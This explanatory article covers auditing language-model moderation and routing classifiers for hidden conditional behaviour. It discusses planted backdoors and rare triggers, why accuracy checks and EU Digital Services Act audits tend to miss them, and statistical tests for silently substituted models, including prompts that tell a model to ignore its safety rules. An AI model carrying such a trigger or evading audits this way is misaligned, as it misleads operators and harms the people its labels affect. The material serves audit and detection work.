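# Black-box audits of language model classifiers for hidden conditional behaviour

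## How language model classifiers are used, and what hidden conditional behaviour is

A language model classifier is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to return one label from a fixed list, such as "violation" or "no violation". Prompting means giving the model instructions along with each text, and fine-tuning means training it further on examples of the task. Platforms use these classifiers to decide which posts to remove, companies to sort customers' messages, and research teams to label more text than they could read themselves.

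A language model classifier can do well on ordinary tests and still have a hidden conditional behaviour, which is a systematic change of label that occurs only when the input contains some undisclosed feature. For example, it might label other posts sensibly but return "no violation" for every post that contains a certain rare phrase, whatever else the post says. Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its training data or the code around it.

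### A post, a ticket and a sentence

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe how classifiers they trained on Meta's moderation tasks handle a post. The system combines an instruction, the policy text and the post into one prompt. In their example, the prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the label can depend on more than the words of the post. The model reasons through the policy and returns its reasoning, a label and the probability that the post breaks the policy. The operator compares that probability with a threshold, which it chose beforehand on a set of checked examples to balance wrongful removals against missed violations. If the probability is above the threshold, the operator removes the post, ranks it lower or sends it to a human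 reviewer.

How many posts reach a person depends on the scores. Liu and colleagues report that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning often already contains the conclusion, and the probability that follows tends to be near 0 or 1. They average over several runs to reduce this effect. An operator who sends reviewers only the posts with intermediate scores will then send few posts, and will miss those that the model confidently mislabels. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, where the system compares each post with a library of past cases and sends it to a person when no past case is similar enough.

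Language model classifiers are already used on a large scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools being tested run on large language models. If the Financial Times figures in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* are right, language models replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, with more than 90% planned for some kinds of content. Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. But according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often take down posts they should leave up, and that they handle nuance worst in languages other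 than English. Neither Meta's average nor the employees' complaints about nuance show whether some rare phrase flips the label. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also treats how to audit such systems as an open question, and its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on ways to test them.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because it charged her card twice. The classifier gets her message and a list of queues. The label "billing" sends the ticket to staff who answer within two hours, while "general feedback" sends it to a queue that staff read on Fridays. The shop deletes nothing and probably never tells her which label her ticket got, so she can't tell a wrong label from slow service. One advantage over moderation is that a person eventually opens the ticket and can move it to the right queue.

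The third input is a sentence in Yoruba, from a collection of a hundred thousand sentences of which native speakers have labelled a few dozen. The research team writes down what each label means, adds the labelled examples, and runs the classifier over the rest. The labels go into a dataset, where nobody appeals against them. Someone then uses the dataset to train another model or to calculate a statistic, such as the share of hostile comments before an election. There is also reason to expect ordinary errors to be more common in Yoruba. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for two models released for labelling text under a written policy. On a general-knowledge exam, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions that the exam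 tests answers in a chat and does not directly measure classification, so the gap may reflect a weaker grasp of Yoruba but does not give an error rate for labels.

### Why operators use language models for this

The older way to build a classifier is to train a smaller model on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a model is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from the examples, so a new rule requires retraining. A language model takes the policy as part of its input, so the operator can edit the text and apply the new rule from the next post onward.

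Rules change, and a single revision can alter many labels. Lu and colleagues assembled 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts on hostility between men and women, and 10,000 of them received a different label after one policy change. (They built the collection to study policy changes, so this share does not estimate the effect of a typical revision.) New labels take time to collect. Liu and colleagues describe a process in which policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, expert reviewers train for a couple of months, and labelling then proceeds at a few hundred examples a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months, and the definition may have changed again by then. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, a paper about auditing this kind of classifier, Liu and Zou (2026) see the same advantage in support routing, where companies keep adding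 categories, and in annotation projects that start from a handful of examples.

Some of the shift comes from changes in which tools are available. Google is retiring Perspective API, which many platforms used to score comments for toxicity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats this as a sign of a wider move to systems whose policies are written in ordinary language. It also identifies the weak point of that design, which is that the model has to interpret a policy that can be ambiguous.

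Operators also want a reason with each label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows an output with a violation flag, the numbers of the rules that apply, a confidence level and a one-sentence explanation that the post compares a protected group to animals. A short explanation or quotation of this kind is called a rationale, and an output that gives only the chosen label is called a hard label. A reviewer can check a rationale like this one against the post in seconds, but it is a poor guide to what caused the label. In training runs that rewarded only the correct final label, Liu and colleagues saw explanations shrink from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and found that models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected answer. Liu and Zou accept that a rationale proves nothing, but they still use a loose fit between the rationale and the input as a warning sign.

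OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading language models, which are also slow and expensive to run. Internally, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to the language models. An auditor who tests a "classifier" from outside is often testing a similar chain of components, such as a fast filter, a language model, a threshold and perhaps a list of words. The auditor sees only the input text and the final decision, and any of the components may have caused a strange label.

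### The terms, and a running example

The trigger is the feature that sets off a hidden conditional behaviour, and the target label is the label the classifier gives when the trigger is present. A trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a whole sentence, or several common words that have an effect only together. It can also be a grammatical construction, a style of writing or a topic, none of which a word search would find. An auditor who tests a long list of suspicious words therefore learns little about other kinds of trigger.

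A platform might receive one million posts a day, ten of which contain the trigger. Its classifier might mislabel 10% of ordinary posts, which is not unusual for a hard moderation task.

Trigger exposure is the share of inputs in a given stream or test set that contain the trigger. Here it is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. Exposure depends on which texts are measured, so the same trigger can have an exposure of 0.001% on the platform, zero in the operator's test set and 100% in a file a researcher compiled to study it.

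The trigger success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the target label. If nine out of ten posts containing the trigger receive that label, the rate is 90%. This rate has to be compared with how often the same texts would receive the label without the trigger. If the target label is "no violation" and 95% of all posts get that label anyway, a word with no effect would have a trigger success rate of about 95%. Auditors therefore run paired tests, which compare two texts that differ only in the feature under suspicion.

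A detector is any procedure that flags individual decisions as suspicious. Its clean false-positive rate is the share of inputs without a trigger that it flags. This differs from the classifier's own 10% error rate, because the detector may pass a wrongly labelled post and flag a correctly labelled one. On this platform, a clean false-positive rate of 5% would send about 50,000 posts without a trigger to review each day, in an effort to catch the ten that have one.

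### Why the accuracy figure does not move

The operator of this platform tests its classifier in the usual way. It draws 2,000 posts at random, has people label them with care, keeps them out of the training data and counts how often the classifier agrees. The expected number of triggered posts in that set is 2,000 × 0.00001, or 0.02. The probability that it contains none at all is

(1 − 0.00001)^2000 ≈ 0.98.

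So about 98 out of 100 such tests contain no triggered post and cannot reveal the hidden behaviour. The other two help little, because a single triggered post adds at most one mistake. With a 10% error rate, the operator expects about 200 mistakes in 2,000 posts, and that count typically varies by about 13 in either direction between samples. One extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, while random variation is about 0.7 points, so nobody would examine that post more closely.

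Measuring accuracy on all one million posts would hardly make the trigger easier to detect. Even if the trigger produced a wrong label every time, accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89.9991%, because about nine of the ten triggered posts would otherwise have been labelled correctly. The appeals desk has the same difficulty, with ten triggered errors a day among 100,000 ordinary mistakes. A larger random sample would be slow to label. The operator would need roughly 300,000 posts for a 95% chance of including even one triggered post, and labelling them would take about nineteen years at three hundred expert labels a week.

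Liu and Zou experimentally planted backdoors (hidden conditional behaviours put in on purpose) in two open models of seven billion parameters each. They used four families of trigger and five labelling tasks, two on film reviews and the others on question types, toxic comments and news topics. The classifiers labelled between 84.0% and 96.8% of clean texts correctly, and gave the target label to at least 98.7% of texts with the trigger. Someone who saw only the clean figures would have deployed any of these classifiers. The experiment establishes that a classifier can be accurate on clean texts and still have a trigger that works almost every time. It cannot show how hard such a trigger is to encounter, because 300 of the 500 texts in each test run contained one. It also cannot show how common backdoors are in systems that people use, because Liu and Zou planted these themselves.

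Ten misclassified posts can matter even when 100,000 others are also wrong, partly because of where the errors fall. Ordinary mistakes are spread, though unevenly, over many people and subjects. A trigger could be the name of one company, town or candidate, in which case every mistake it causes affects that same subject. In the annotation case, the ten sentences may be all that the dataset contains on the subject.

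### Where a conditional behaviour comes from

An auditor who finds that a phrase flips the label cannot tell why from the outputs alone, because at least four quite different causes can produce them.

The most ordinary kind of hidden condition is a keyword rule that the operator has not disclosed. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes blocklists as among the first automated methods that many services adopt, and one of its examples is a rule that blocks any comment containing a particular word. If such a list runs before or after the language model, the word produces a fixed label and the model plays no part in it. Allowlists instead protect certain accounts from mistaken penalties. The guide cites Meta's XCheck programme, which gave some accounts a second layer of review. The Oversight Board criticised Meta in 2021 for failing to provide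 relevant information about the programme. XCheck's condition was the identity of the account, so a test that submitted only text would never have triggered it.

A classifier can learn a shortcut from its training data without anyone intending it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million black-box queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently rely on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, the services flag too many posts that argue against hate speech and too many slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Training data can lead to such shortcuts. In one hate speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues discuss, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones, so a model could score well by learning one person's vocabulary.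 Group names are common enough that a test set of moderate size will contain many of them, but a shortcut that depends on a rare word would be as hard to find as a backdoor.

Configuration errors are a more likely source of hidden conditional behaviour now that the policy is a piece of text. Lu and colleagues point out that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content. OpenAI tells users to specify which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and reports that each additional policy in the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. In a system like CaseLaw, the error could be in a single record. Every past case there has a label and its own similarity threshold, and each case that resembles the new post closely enough casts one vote. When only one case qualifies, its label decides the result, so one mislabelled case would cause errors on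 every post that resembled it and no other case in the library. Changing the model could have a similar effect even if the policy stayed the same. The Decoder reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation.

A planted backdoor is deliberate, as is an operator's keyword rule, but the operator adds the rule to enforce a policy, while whoever plants a backdoor wants the label to depart from the policy when the trigger appears. Liu and Zou note that fine-tuning by third parties gives more people an opportunity to interfere, and many operators do not train their own models from scratch. A backdoor also differs from the other three because its author knows the trigger and can put it into as many posts as they like, whereas exposure to an accidental trigger depends on what people happen to write. An operator whose records show ten posts a day containing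 the backdoor's trigger therefore cannot rely on that figure to predict next week's number.

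## Deciding what to establish and what access is needed

An auditor who reports that a classifier "passed" may mean that it makes few mistakes, or that it has no hidden conditional behaviour at all. These statements need very different evidence, and nobody can establish the stronger one merely by sending texts and reading labels. The auditor therefore has to settle on a claim before choosing any tests. Five claims come up in this kind of audit, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another:

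1. The error rate is below a stated bound.
2. A named trigger has no effect.
3. A hidden conditional behaviour exists.
4. No hidden conditional behaviour exists.
5. Someone planted the behaviour on purpose.

### What each claim needs

To bound the error rate, the auditor needs a random sample of the texts the claim covers, with carefully checked labels. On the platform with a million posts a day, a sample of 2,000 posts would typically contain about 200 mistakes. The auditor could then conclude that the error rate on those posts, in that period, is below 12%, since a true rate of 12% would rarely produce so few mistakes. The same bound would hold for a classifier with a trigger that appears in ten posts per million.

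An auditor can test a named trigger without a random sample of the whole stream. Suppose a former employee alleges that mentioning a certain company protects posts from removal. The auditor draws posts at random from those the classifier labels "violation", adds the company's name to a copy of each, and compares the labels. (Posts already labelled "no violation" are no use for this test, because the name could not clear them.) If the name cleared 1% of such posts, the chance of seeing no change in 300 pairs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 unchanged pairs, which take 600 queries, are good evidence that the name clears less than about 1% of posts like these. They don't prove that the name has no effect, and they don't test other spellings or the name combined with a second word.

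The hard part of proving that a hidden conditional behaviour exists is finding a candidate. Once the auditor has one, this claim is the easiest to prove. Suppose adding the company's name to 50 posts changes 45 labels, while adding a different company's name to the same posts changes two. The first name clearly has an effect, and the behaviour is hidden if the operator has disclosed no such rule. The auditor doesn't have to decide what the correct labels were, because the test compares the classifier's outputs with each other. The trigger exposure doesn't matter for this claim either.

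Establishing absence is much harder because the claim covers every possible input. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The number of queries needed grows quickly even for simple triggers. A list of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs, which an auditor sending a thousand queries a second could try in two weeks, using one carrier text for each pair. Trying every combination of three words at the same speed would take about 660 years, and would still not cover triggers based on styles, topics or whole sentences. The auditor can instead test a narrower claim, such as "No single word on this list changes the label of any of these 20 posts". This is much weaker than "no hidden behaviour exists", and a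 press release could easily confuse the two, but the auditor can check it completely with a million queries if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

Paired tests cannot show that someone deliberately planted the behaviour, because a backdoor and an innocent cause can produce the same labels. The evidence has to come from the system's history, such as the training data, the record of changes to the code and prompt, and who was able to make those changes. An odd trigger, such as a string of characters that nobody would write by chance, makes planting more plausible but doesn't identify who did it.

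It also matters who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a default assumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They compare the default to a legal presumption, which whoever disagrees must disprove. If the presumption is that the classifier has no hidden behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing leaves the presumption in place but hasn't proved it. If the operator has to prove absence instead, the operator faces the same 660 years. Neither rule is obviously right for a rare trigger. Readers can interpret "we found nothing" only if the auditor states the presumption and how likely the tests were to detect a hidden behaviour if one existed.

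### Who audits, and what each can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access beyond the black box. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns. White-box access gives the auditor the weights and internal computations and lets them fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and deployed the system, including code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An auditor can have one kind without another. The word lists and prompts around a classifier are outside-the-box material, even though they can decide a label by themselves.

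An outside researcher with only a platform's public interface is in the weakest position. They can publish a test post and see whether it stays up, but a human reviewer may have made that decision instead of the classifier. If the classifier also reads account details, posting the same text from two accounts gives it two different inputs. Publishing thousands of near-identical posts may get an account suspended, which limits the number of tests, and some of the posts may harm people who read them.

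A customer that pays for a moderation service can send as many texts as its budget and contract allow, and often gets a score as well as a label. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services of this sort. The customer also has its own stream of posts, which is the right population for a claim about the error rate it experiences. It could establish that a phrase flips the label, but would need the vendor's training data and word lists to find out why.

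The operator's own team has the most access. It can read the prompt, thresholds, word lists and logs, and it can inspect the weights if it runs the model itself. If it rents the model from another company, it has only black-box access to that component. Its main weakness is that it isn't independent. Casper and colleagues observe that developers evaluated most proprietary systems in-house and chose which results to disclose. If the audit is meant to find out whether someone planted a behaviour, the team's own colleagues may be among those who had the opportunity.

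Cen and Alur call a team of this kind an internal auditor. They call an independent firm hired by the audited organisation an external auditor. Third-party auditors, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, are neither part of the organisation nor hired by it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires external auditors. The platform chooses and pays them, but the law gives them far more access than a researcher has.

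### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Article 37, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. An audit firm must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, must not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why it could not audit any part it left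 out.

The audit assesses compliance with the Act, and no article requires a platform to show that its classifiers have no hidden conditional behaviour. The closest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require a platform to assess how its moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service affect certain large-scale risks, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. An auditor could treat a hidden trigger as part of those risks, but a platform could also receive a positive opinion even if nobody had looked for a trigger.

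The rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) affect how likely an auditor is to look for hidden conditional behaviour. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute, and platforms must give them access to information systems and testing environments. Article 10 always requires auditors to test internal controls, the checks a platform uses to monitor its own compliance. When they assess compliance itself, including that of algorithmic systems, they must analyse the available information but need to run tests only if they have reasonable doubts or judge a test necessary. The preamble goes further and recommends that audits of algorithmic systems include tests, such as independently reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, and adversarial testing, in which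 the auditor looks for inputs that make the system fail.

This scheme is poorly suited to detecting a rare trigger, because the trigger gives the auditor no reason for doubt. The auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, which the classifier would still meet. The platform's accuracy figure would be correct, so an auditor checking for misstatements would find none. Samples have to be representative, so they would almost never include a triggered post. A more suspicious auditor could still work within the rules, under which auditors set the threshold at which a deviation affects their findings and may express it in words instead of numbers. A threshold such as "any undisclosed exemption for a named company" would make ten triggered posts a day significant.

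Article 15 requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools, together with the tools' purposes and any safeguards (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set common templates, and the Commission says the first reports to follow them came out in February 2026. Auditors must check that the information the Act requires a platform to publish contains no material error or omission. These requirements are relevant only to the claim that the error rate is below a bound.

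Regulators can demand data from a platform and make it explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers get access under Article 40. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for them. They can ask a platform directly for public data, or they can apply to a regulator for vetted status and request internal data. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern the risks that the Act covers.

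The second route could help someone who suspects a hidden behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers may request, including data on moderation systems, logs of changes to them, and archives of moderated content. A change log might show when someone added a rule. An archive that contains only the posts a platform acted on would be less useful, because a trigger that produces "no violation" keeps posts out of it. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't hold the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but the Commission's examples do not include sending new texts to a classifier. A vetted researcher may therefore be able to read a record of changes but still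 have to publish test posts like anyone else.

Access remains difficult in practice. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this research. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission is also examining researchers' data access in its proceedings against TikTok, and adopted preliminary findings on it in October 2025. Most operators never face an Article 37 audit. An online shop that sorts its tickets with a classifier is exempt if it is below the 45 million threshold, and a research team labelling Yoruba sentences is exempt because it doesn't run a platform.

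### What the 2026 audits did

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, saying that the authorities held more detailed information than they did. KPMG, which audited TikTok, did not assess the platform's measures to protect minors, its transparency obligations or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were looking into them. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online marketplace Shein. These partly concerned how Shein explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. Deloitte said it had been unable to obtain all the relevant information about the European Commission's proceedings, which opened in February and cover addictive design, the transparency of recommender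 systems and the sale of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The law allows this if the auditor explains why, but it leaves a gap in outside scrutiny where regulators had most cause for concern, at least until the regulators finish. Scott and Jahangir do not specify which of TikTok's transparency obligations KPMG left out. If they include the Article 15 reporting duty, nobody outside the platform and the regulators has checked the accuracy figures for that year.

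Auditors did contradict platforms elsewhere. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also concluded that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough, although AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low". Both conclusions concern whether a platform's measures are adequate, which an auditor can judge from documents and aggregate figures without sending any text to a classifier.

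It is harder to establish whether any auditor did send texts. KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, reviewed the reports that platforms published in 2024 and found that they generally set out detailed test procedures and a conclusion for each article of the Act (KPMG, 2025). But the Commission's rules define "test" broadly enough to include almost any check. An auditor could test an internal control by confirming that staff reviewed the classifier's accuracy every quarter, or test the classifier itself by sending it 5,000 posts and comparing its labels with those of trained reviewers. Neither KPMG's summary nor Scott and Jahangir's account establishes that auditors did the latter for moderation.

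A reader can look for the answer in each report's methods section, where the auditor has to describe the tests and justify any sample size. The useful details are who chose the texts, whether the auditor or the platform ran them, and whether they went to the live system or a test copy. A report that describes only policies, interviews and a review of the platform's own measurements is evidence about how the platform manages its classifier, but gives no independent evidence on any of the five claims.

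### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Since nobody can try every input, auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and typical test sets miss some failures, including backdoors. Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal computations to guide the search for bad inputs or to look for signs of a failure inside the model. The paper reviews earlier research and does not measure how often auditors with different access find the same planted trigger, so it is better evidence that white-box access helps than of how much it helps.

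Cen and Alur also accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, but they regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have and think it has advantages over other kinds of access. The operator doesn't have to reveal proprietary code or data. The auditor can run the same tests on different models, repeat them cheaply, and try situations that haven't arisen yet. Most importantly, in their view, evidence from queries can be attributed conclusively to the system, whereas evidence from its code or training data only suggests what the system will do. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole development process, because a procedure that works at scale cannot be tailored to every system.

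The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also call queries useful. They disagree about what an auditor should ask for next. When the trigger is rare, the answer depends on whether the auditor already has a candidate trigger.

If the auditor has no idea what the trigger is, Casper and colleagues are right about queries, because neither random posts nor guesses are likely to hit on it. Cen and Alur's hypothesis test quantifies this weakness but doesn't remove it. They argue that once the auditor has fixed the terms of the test, working out the necessary evidence is a statistical exercise, but here the answer is the 300,000 random posts calculated earlier. Even so, weights may not be the best thing to ask for next. If the cause is a word list applied before the model, the weights contain no trace of it, while a person with access to the list could find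 the entry in minutes. Casper and colleagues also note that guided searches are harder with text than with images, because words can't be adjusted a little at a time, and that some black-box searches are competitive on language models. Their case for outside-the-box access is stronger here than their case for access to the model's internals.

Now suppose the former employee has named the company. The 300 paired tests cost little to run, and they test the whole chain of filter, model and threshold that handles a real post. An auditor who studied only the weights might find that the model reacts strongly to the name, but that wouldn't show that any post escapes removal, since another component could override the model. Cen and Alur's point about attribution is convincing in this case. So is their point about situations that haven't arisen, because the auditor can test the name before anyone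 has used it in a post. If the operator replaces the model, repeating the same 300 pairs can establish whether the old trigger still works, but it won't reveal a trigger that only the new model has.

An auditor appointed under the Digital Services Act could combine the two approaches, because the rules give access to both the documents and a testing environment. The efficient order would be to read the word lists, prompts and change logs first, then run paired tests on each unexplained condition to establish which ones change a label. This would miss any trigger that the model learned in training and that nobody wrote down, and it would depend on the testing environment behaving like the live service. The Commission's rules cover that last problem by counting an error or omission in the testing environment as a misstatement by the platform, even if it was unintentional.

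## Checking that the system tested is the system in service

An audit result applies only to the configuration that produced the labels, meaning the combination of model version, prompt, threshold, keyword lists, account type and region. Suppose an auditor finds in March that adding a company's name to 300 posts changes no labels, and in April the operator puts the name on an allowlist. The result is still correct for the March system, but it is not evidence of how the system labels posts after the change.

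Auditors often don't hear about such changes. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) sent about 99,000 short texts to Google's Perspective API, which had already scored them before September 2020. By February 2023 the number it rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Some updates appear to have had no formal announcement. Scores also went out of date within months. Rescoring the stored texts on HELM, a public benchmark about six months old, changed one toxicity figure for 13 of 37 language models.

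Services built on large language models change too. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so their results don't show how often moderation services change, but they are a reason to check for changes during an audit.

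### Recording the configuration

The name of a model may not identify its version. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* tells users to request "omni-moderation-latest" and warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules that depend on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives a dated name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". An auditor who records only "omni-moderation-latest" can't later tell which version produced the labels.

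A useful record covers every part of the system that could change a label:

| Part | A change that could alter labels | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider points "latest" to a new model | The dated name, or the alias and the time of each query |
| Prompt | Staff reword one clause of the policy | The full text, or the operator's version number |
| Threshold | The operator raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 | The value for each label |
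| Keyword lists | Staff exempt a company's name | A dated copy, and whether the list runs before or after the model |
| Account type | Business accounts get an extra review | The account's status, age and profile |
| Region | One country has a stricter policy | The account's country, the connection's country and the language |

An outside researcher will have to write "unknown" in several rows. The dates are then even more important, because someone with access to the operator's change log can use them to fill in the gaps later.

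### Using the ordinary route and comparing with the logs

Auditors should submit test inputs through the same interface that users post through, and from the same kind of account. A special testing address may skip the keyword list or call a newer model. Even two services that advertise the same model can behave differently. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 34 pairs of providers. The two providers in each pair claimed to serve the same model, but in 10 pairs their answers differed as much as those of different models.

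Submitting each post only once may also miss a fault that affects only some servers. Chauvin and colleagues cite a case at Anthropic in 2025 in which infrastructure bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded answers to 16% of requests to one model. If a faulty server handled 16% of requests at random, one submission would have a 16% chance of reaching it, and ten would have about an 83% chance of reaching it at least once. Ten submissions from one account would help less if the service kept sending that account to the same server.

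An auditor with access to the operator's logs can check the test system directly. The auditor draws 300 recent decisions at random, sends the same inputs to the test system and counts the labels that differ. The replay has to include everything the live classifier received, such as the account's biography and follower count, and the comparison should use the classifier's own output, since a human reviewer may have changed the final decision. If 6% of the labels differ but only 1% differ when the auditor sends the same inputs to the test system twice, the test system probably isn't equivalent to the live one. (Logs can also contain evidence of a trigger, but here they serve only to match the two systems.)

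The remaining step is to send a fixed set of inputs at the start and end of the audit, and at intervals afterwards. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks that rely on Perspective API. They suggest rescoring a control set whenever a new model is added to the benchmark, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

The auditor should compare the labels one input at a time, because accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. In *HAPI* (2022), a dataset that tracks commercial machine learning services over several years, a Microsoft service for recognising facial emotions changed 3% of its predictions on one set of photographs with almost no change in accuracy. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing confusion matrices, which count how often the service gives each label to inputs of each true class. When an IBM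 speech service lost seven percentage points of accuracy on spoken digits, the matrices showed that much of the loss came from mistaking "four" for "five".

That comparison requires correct labels for the inputs, and it can take many queries. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by grouping inputs by true label and difficulty, then sending more from the groups where the service's answers are least predictable. On real services, this method needed up to 90% fewer samples than random sampling to reach the same precision. The saving applies to estimating how the errors have shifted. An auditor who only wants to know whether anything has changed does not need correct labels.

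### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests for customers who suspect that a provider is serving a cheaper model than the one they pay for. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the service with a genuine copy of the claimed model that the auditor runs locally:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with the local copy.
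2. The auditor uses the local copy to score all the answers. At each token (a word or part of a word), the copy ranks every possible token from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates r = (a + U × b) / 100. Here a is the number of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, b is the number that tie with it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
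4. If the two models are the same, the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor applies a standard test of evenness, the Cramér–von Mises test, and reports a difference if chance alone would produce such an uneven spread less than 5% of the time.

The test needs only 100 queries to the service, plus 10,000 local answers. Zhu and colleagues ran 500 trials in each setting and varied the share of answers that came from the altered model from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. The rate was lower for quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save money. It was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies and about 5% for two of the three 8-bit copies, no better than the false-alarm rate. When the researchers ran the correct model on a different type of graphics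 processor, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials.

Matching a single reference copy is a strict standard, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose the temperature (how random the model's answers are), whether to penalise repeated words and whether to add a default prompt, and they usually don't document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that allows for such differences.

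Their auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, and the score for an answer is

z = (observed surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause across the whole batch. Individual answers from another model tend to remain surprising, so the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the same procedure on local answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time, then uses the largest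 of these counts. For short answers from one model, the threshold was seven out of 200.

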